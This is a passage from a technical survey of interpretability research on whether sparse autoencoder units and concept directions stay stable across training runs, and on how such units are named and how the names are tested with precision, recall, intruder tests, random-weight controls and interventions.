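JumpReLU looks like a good compromise, since it had about a third as many unstable units as Top-K and nearly the same explained variance. Training longer helped less, and about 8% of the Top-K units were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

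Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and few of the units were stable. Checking stability can therefore help identify units that don't reflect anything the network has learned, even when their automatic descriptions sound plausible.

### Fewer units, more agreement

A small dictionary can be much more stable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs to find the kinds of steps that language models take when they reason, such as checking an intermediate result. They averaged the activations over each sentence, trained one 15-unit SAE with five different seeds, and compared every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 units (93.3%) matched, and the mean similarity was 0.886.

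This is far above the 30% for Llama 3 8B, and it fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries share more units. However, the models and the type of activation also differed, and averaging over a sentence removes much of the variation between tokens, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the small number of units. A dictionary of 15 units may also describe the main kinds of reasoning step, but it is too small to include a unit for something as specific as a Supreme Court citation.

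### Building directions from real activations

When a user needs thousands of units, one remedy is to limit the directions those units can take. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made each direction a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For instance, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the activations (4, 1) and (1, 4) give the direction (3.25, 1.75). This prevents the SAE from learning a direction unlike anything in the data.

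A large dataset has too many activations for this, so Fel and colleagues first reduced it to 32,000 centroids with k-means. Their relaxed version also lets each direction move a short distance away from the average. The table shows results for 2,000 units on activations from the image network DINOv2. Stability is the average similarity of matched units across four runs. The last two rows show variants of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

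| Method | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Standard SAE | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as the NMF methods and reproduced the activations about as well as the Top-K SAE. Fel and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed. They took the Top-K SAE's score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts return and the rest are new. The average alone can't show this, because it would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by 57 degrees.

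Part of the gain may come from a shared starting point. In the pseudocode from Fel and colleagues, each direction starts at one of the centroids, so runs that use the same centroids begin with the same dictionary. Repeating k-means with a new seed for each run would be a stricter test.

The method also did better in a test with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and gave each SAE as many units as there were kinds of object. They measured how accurately the best unit for each kind detected it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94% and the Top-K SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of kinds, because most kinds of object are missing from any one collage.

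### Pooling units from several runs

Another remedy is to keep only the units that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the units of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining unit reappeared in other runs. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reliable units and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, while one built from the least reliable units did much worse.

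The new SAE's units are stable largely because Gerasimov and colleagues selected them for stability. Selecting them this way is still useful to someone who wants a dictionary others can reproduce, though it requires training several SAEs. The extra training also made some units less stable, which suggests that directions that rarely reappear can help reconstruct the activations.

### Computing the weights separately for each activation

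An ordinary SAE calculates its weights in one quick step, and these may not be the best weights for its dictionary. Training then adjusts the directions to suit imperfect weights. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that this makes the dictionaries differ between runs. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best weights for every activation before each update of the dictionary:

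minimise ½‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ over weights cᵢ of zero or more.

The penalty makes the weights too small. If an activation is exactly 3 times one unit's direction and λ is 1, the penalty reduces the best weight from 3 to 2. ConSDL therefore uses the penalty only to decide which units are active, then recalculates their weights without it. ConSDL also penalises units that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

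Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two image encoders and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL's matched directions had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for the six SAEs. The weights of its matched units had an average correlation across inputs of 0.78, which is 35.9% higher than the SAE average. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, ConSDL was only 1.9% higher on similarity and 13.3% higher on correlation. Its clearest advantage is that it did well on both measures, while the SAE with the most similar directions had much less consistent weights.

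Without the penalty on similar units, ConSDL's directions were more consistent between runs on CLIP, scoring 0.85 instead of 0.78. But 5,564 of its 12,288 units were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full version. Duplicates can inflate a consistency score because each has several possible matches in the other run, so researchers should count them before comparing methods.

One-to-one matching works less well for dictionaries of different sizes. In ConSDL's dictionary of 3,072 units for CLIP, one unit responded to golden retrievers. The larger dictionary had six related units, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. One-to-one matching can pair the original unit with only one of these, so the other five look new even though they split up a concept the smaller dictionary already had.

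ConSDL takes longer to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models. They did not compare it with archetypal SAEs, so it is unclear which method is more stable under the same conditions.

### Concept directions and their random examples

Concept activation vectors also vary with the random pictures used to compute them. *FastCAV* compared 60 concept pictures with 30 different sets of 60 random pictures. For linear classifiers, the average similarity between two vectors for the same concept was 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. For vectors that point towards the mean of the concept's activations, it was 0.60 to 0.83. Both kinds of vector were about equally accurate at detecting the concepts.

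Because there are far more dimensions than pictures, many boundaries separate the two groups, and training a classifier may produce any of them. Randomness in training added to the variation. The means are steadier partly because the concept pictures stayed the same, so one of the two averages behind each vector never changed. This stability doesn't show that other pictures of the concept would give the same vector.

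A stable vector is also of little use if it can't detect its concept. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies the average similarity between runs by the F1 score, which measures how well the vectors distinguish the concept from other concepts. A similarity of 0.9 and an F1 score of 0.6 would give a score of 0.54. By this measure, aggregating the activations to reduce the number of dimensions could make the vectors more stable.

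Using more random pictures makes the vectors more similar, but it may not make the TCAV scores computed from them more stable. Suppose a class has ten pictures, and moving towards the concept raises the logit for six, lowers it for two and doesn't change it for the other two. A tiny error in the vector decides whether each of the last two counts as positive, so the score can range from 0.6 to 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores often stopped falling as they added random pictures, and they attribute this to such borderline cases.

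Averaging the scores from 20 independent sets reduces the variance to a twentieth of that of a single score. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend one large random set when the vector itself matters, for example to steer a model, and several smaller sets when the aim is a TCAV score.

### Equally accurate models that use different concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a fixed list of concepts, so the same names return every time, but the concepts it relies on can change. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for models that are almost equally accurate but use different concepts. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a chosen margin of a good model's loss. Feng and colleagues set the margin at about 1.5 percentage points each for the answers and the concepts.

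Feng and colleagues trained ten CBMs together on a shared, frozen image encoder, giving each model a small set of its own weights. A term in the loss rewarded the models for producing different concept scores. They then listed the ten most important concepts for each model and counted the distinct concepts across the ten lists. The count would be 10 if all the models relied on the same concepts.

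| Dataset | Different seeds only | Trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
| Birds | 51 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36 | 57 |

One model recognised a beaver mostly by the absence of properties such as stripes, flight and a desert habitat. Another relied on the beaver's small size and chewing teeth. Each explanation is correct for its own model, but neither shows which properties are necessary for recognising a beaver.

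Models that differed only in their seeds also had varied lists, although their concept scores were fairly similar in the examples that Feng and colleagues examined. The models trained to differ had less similar scores but detected the concepts with nearly the same accuracy. They must therefore have detected most of the same concepts and differed mainly in the size of each score and the weight it received. So some of the variety may come from leakage.

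This variety lets a user whose model relies on "jungle" to recognise deer switch to an equally accurate one that gives the concept less weight. Across ten models with similar accuracy on celebrity photographs, the difference between two groups in the share of true cases recognised ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing among models could lead to cherry-picking and suggest fixing the criteria beforehand. A user should also confirm the result on new data, because the smallest of ten measured differences may be small partly by chance.

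### Why agreement does not prove correctness

There is some evidence that stable units are more likely to be correct. Choi and colleagues generated artificial activations from known dictionaries in 16 settings and trained ConSDL and the six types of SAE on them. The more closely a method's runs agreed, the better they recovered the true dictionary. The correlation was 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the weights. Choi and colleagues point out that consistency alone doesn't establish that a method has recovered the true dictionary. Their artificial activations were exact weighted sums of a few directions, which real activations may not be.

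Every run of a method can repeat the same systematic fault. Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so it gives the same directions each time on the same data. For the seven striped and red objects in the dictionary example, those directions are "striped or red" and "striped rather than red", and repeating the analysis will not produce "striped" and "red". SAEs with different seeds may also all learn a combined "striped red" unit, because they have the same sparsity penalty.

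Changing the method as well as the seed helps to expose such faults. If NMF and an SAE both find a "striped" unit, the sparsity penalty is less likely to have caused it. But both methods can pick up a cue that accompanies the concept in every picture, like the fences and riders in the horse photographs, and we can only detect that mistake by using different pictures.

Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a unit is wrong either, because very different directions can detect the same concept, as they did in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment with random labelling errors. When a unit has no match in another run, the researcher should check whether any unit or small group of units in that run responds to the same new inputs before concluding that the concept has disappeared.

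## Naming the units found and testing the names

A unit found in every run is still only a direction or a cluster until someone works out which concept it represents. Its name is a guess about which inputs activate it. The guess can be wrong because the unit is active on some inputs without the concept or inactive on some that have it.

Zhang and colleagues treat naming as matching the inputs that activate a unit with the inputs that show a concept. In their example, a unit is active on every tiger but also on cars, so "tiger" describes only part of what it detects. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) measure the match with precision, the share of the unit's activating inputs that show the concept, and recall, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit.

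Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 photographs in a collection. Of these, 400 show a bridge, and the whole collection has 500 pictures of bridges. The name "bridge" then has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. The F1 score combines them:

2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53.

### Ways to find a name

The simplest way to name a unit is to have people look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and say what those inputs have in common, as volunteers did for ACE's clusters. This works for a few dozen units.

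If the encoder is CLIP, it maps images and text into the same vector space, so a program can name each unit with the word whose vector is closest to the unit's direction. Nobody has to look at images to name the units, but the program returns a word even when none fits.

For text, researchers usually ask a language model to name each unit. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) marked the activating tokens in 40 short passages for each unit, then gave the passages to Llama 3.1 70B and asked for a brief description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million units.

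### Why the strongest examples flatter a unit

The 20 photographs that activate the "bridge" unit most strongly might all show bridges, even though 600 of the 1,000 photographs that activate it don't. Someone who saw only those 20 would be confident in the name and wouldn't know about the 100 bridges that the unit misses.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the most strongly activating examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but didn't cover the rest. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths helped, although some of the resulting descriptions were too broad to be useful.

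An intruder test can measure how much weak examples differ from strong ones. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a judge sees five passages, four that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the unit's activation range, so the test can use weak examples as well as strong ones.

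Paulo and Belrose judged 56 units from a small language model themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with the strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the units similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, so a language model can replace human judges here.

In another version, all five passages activated the same unit, but four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. Some of the difference may be in how strongly the passages express the same concept, since a unit for anger could respond weakly to mild annoyance.

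Like the decoy test on Qwen's clusters, an intruder test can only show that a unit's examples have something in common. The test doesn't use the unit's name, so it can't show whether the name is accurate.

### Discover-then-Name

*Discover-then-Name* uses the nearest-word method to build a complete classifier. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 8,192 units on the 1,024-number activations of a CLIP image encoder, using a large collection of web images. It names each unit after the word, from the 20,000 most common in English, whose CLIP vector has the highest cosine similarity to the unit's direction. For each task, it then trains a linear predictor on the units' activations, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero. The same named units serve every task, whereas a label-free concept bottleneck model (CBM) needs a new concept list for each one.

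| Dataset | Linear classifier on the activations | Label-free CBM | Discover-then-Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 65.1% | 67.5% |

The bottleneck costs little accuracy, but as with random projections, this says almost nothing about the names.

To check the names, 22 people rated 15 units: five with directions very close to their word, five at a middle distance, and five far from it. For each unit, participants saw the four images that activated it most strongly from each of three datasets. They rated the SAE's units as more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and rated units as less consistent the further they were from their word. A low cosine similarity between a unit's direction and its word is therefore a useful warning, although the study covered few units and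 showed only the images that activated them most strongly.

A second check used all the images in a dataset of scenes with 102 labelled attributes. This time the attributes served as the vocabulary, and units with the same name were merged. The Jaccard index, which is the number of correctly predicted attributes divided by the number that are predicted, present or both, averaged 18.3%. At that score, if a picture has ten attributes and the method predicts ten, about three are correct. Comparing each picture directly with the attribute names in CLIP gave 22.0%, so someone who already has a list of concepts may not need the SAE.

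The vocabulary also limits the names. Two units received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each unit the right name. Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary instead changed the names to "Prague" and "Lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of the two types. A strange name may therefore belong to a coherent unit.

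### Testing a written description

In a detection test, a second language model reads a unit's description and predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the model predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues note that a description can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it gets the tokens right and the context wrong.

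High accuracy in a detection test can hide a unit's low recall, meaning that the unit misses most passages that fit its description. Suppose the test has 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and the description fits 90% of the active ones and 10% of the inactive ones. The accuracy is 90%. But if the unit is active on only 1% of ordinary passages, then 0.9% of all passages fit the description and activate the unit, while 9.9% fit the description but don't activate it. Only one in twelve passages that fit the description would activate the unit.

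The inactive passages should also be difficult. For a unit named "river bank", passages about banks that lend money are a better test than random passages.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a unit's description by having a language model use it to write five passages that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The researcher then compares the unit's average response to each set. This can expose a unit that doesn't respond to the concept it is named for. However, language models tend to write typical examples, so a "starts with S" unit that doesn't respond to the word "short" because of absorption could easily pass.

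The way a test set is built may also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE units. Most active passages had been cut so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, scored 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When Chen instead placed the marks on inactive passages at random, the rule's score fell to 88.0%.

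The few informative cases showed no sign that the language models used this shortcut. Repeating any such test with the descriptions shuffled among the units is still worthwhile. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions clearly mattered there.

Scores for single units are noisy, too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the sample of passages, the wording of the descriptions and the model that wrote them. In simulation tests on a small language model, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For three of the four scores studied, the ten best units in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or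 less. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable. A researcher should therefore average over several samples before rejecting a name.

### Plausible names without learned concepts

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had another model describe the units. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores were about as high as for the trained version. The scores fell almost to chance in a further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

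A random network still gives the word "river" a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a "river" unit and a language model can describe it correctly. High average scores therefore don't prove that a network learned the named concepts in training. But the experiment doesn't show that the names are wrong, or that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. In later layers, units from the trained model responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few.

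In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the trained Gemma-2-2B network but kept each dictionary unit's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Using descriptions of these units, a language model distinguished passages that activated a unit from passages that didn't with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE.

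The restriction is fairly loose. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the part of the SAE that decides when a unit is active was trained without restriction. SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse on some tests, as one would expect if training the directions matters. Even so, a two-point advantage in description scores is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts.

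### Known concepts that SAEs miss

Even if every name is correct, the named units may leave out most of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE as many units as there were directions and matched the number active at a time.

When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. A Top-K SAE recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%. They mainly found the most common concepts. When every concept was equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9%, but the others still found almost none.

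These figures depend heavily on the artificial data. In a similar experiment by Choi and colleagues, where all concepts were equally common, the average similarity between a Top-K SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.98 for 3,072 concepts but only 0.18 for 12,288. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a real network. The experiments do show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while missing most of the concepts, so the absence of a named unit is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

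### Does stability predict meaning?

If stable units were usually the meaningful ones, researchers could save effort by naming only those. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests whether stable units are more meaningful in Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures. Biologists have already labelled many of the relevant concepts, such as which amino acid occupies each position and which positions bind zinc.

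For each concept in each of 21 layers, one study took the unit with the highest F1 score and measured its stability, meaning how closely it matched units from two other seeds. Across these 735 units, stability and F1 had a correlation of 0.51. Within a single type of concept, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

| Type of concept | Average F1 | Units found with all three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
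| Local shape of the protein chain | 0.67 | 16% |
| Biological function | 0.21 | 15% |

Much of the overall correlation arises because amino acids are both easy to detect and stable. Stability can therefore help to find units for amino acids, but it is of little use for judging which of two functional units fits its name better.

Jedryszek and Crook also had a language model judge 141 rarely active units from one layer in an intruder test. Nine of the 17 most stable units passed, as did eight of the other 124. Testing only the stable units would have been much less work but would have missed eight of the 17 units that passed. A simpler filter, based on how consistently a unit responded to one amino acid, selected 25 units, including 14 of those that passed. The language model seems to have relied mostly on amino acids, because a rule that compared only those did slightly better.

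They then turned the names into predictions. If a unit detects positions that bind zinc, for instance, it should be active there more often than on the same amino acids elsewhere. The comparison uses the same amino acids because a unit that responds to every histidine will often be active at zinc sites, many of which contain histidine. All 17 names were right about the amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable names were right about the context.

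Four zinc units passed, as did a unit for the histidine in a three-amino-acid pattern found in certain enzymes. The histidine unit detected nine of the 23 examples in the data, a recall of 39%. All five units were unstable, with stability scores of 0.21 to 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have discarded them even though they were among the most interesting finds.

### Interventions on named units

To test whether a named unit affects the output, researchers remove it, steer with it or replace its value.

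*Discover-then-Name* tested the removal of units from a classifier that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the classifier could rely on the background. The researchers limited the classifier to five units per class and sorted the units by name into bird concepts, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach". Keeping only the bird units raised accuracy on test pictures with mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%, while removing them lowered it to 60.8%. The names were evidently good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, but the "gull" unit need not detect gulls in particular, since a unit for water birds in general would have had the same effect.

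Removing a unit that is rarely active hardly changes the average result. If a unit is active on 1% of texts and removing it changes the answer for half of those, the removal changes only 0.5% of all answers. Le Bail and colleagues therefore also measure the effect on just the texts where the unit is active, which is 50% in this example.

Steering adds a unit's direction to the activations. Paulo and colleagues score the unit's name by how much the steered text raises the probability a language model assigns to it. If the probability of "reputation" rises from 0.5% to 2%, the score is log(2/0.5) = 1.39. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can make almost any unit produce repetitive, easily described text.

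This method can name units that are hard to describe from their inputs. One unit in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. As with Steerling-8B, successful steering shows that the direction can produce the named effect, not that it normally does.

Replacement copies a unit's value from one input to another. In a test called RAVEL, researchers transfer some units' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Success shows that the transferred units together carry information about the country and little about the language. It doesn't confirm the units' individual names, because researchers train a program to choose the units. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries kept near random directions did as well on this test as ordinary ones, scoring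 0.73 compared with 0.72.

### Accepting or rejecting a name

These checks suggest a short protocol:

1. Write the name using examples from the unit's whole range of activation, and keep other examples for testing.
2. Measure precision on new active examples, including weak ones. If 40 of 50 random examples fit, precision is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points.
3. Measure recall on inputs collected because they show the concept, without looking at the unit's activations. Add near misses, such as piers and aqueducts for "bridge".
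4. Repeat any automatic scoring with shuffled names. If the claim is that the network learned the concept, run the extraction on a copy with random weights as well.
5. If the claim is that the unit affects the output, remove it where it is active and compare the effect with removing other units of similar strength.

The precision and recall a name needs depend on how it will be used. Low recall is acceptable when searching for examples of bridges, but not when checking that a network ignores bridges. If precision is high and recall is low, a narrower name such as "suspension bridge" may fit. If precision is low, the unit may need a broader name or may mix several concepts. A revised name needs new test examples, because the old ones have already influenced it. If no name passes, it is better to leave the unit unnamed.
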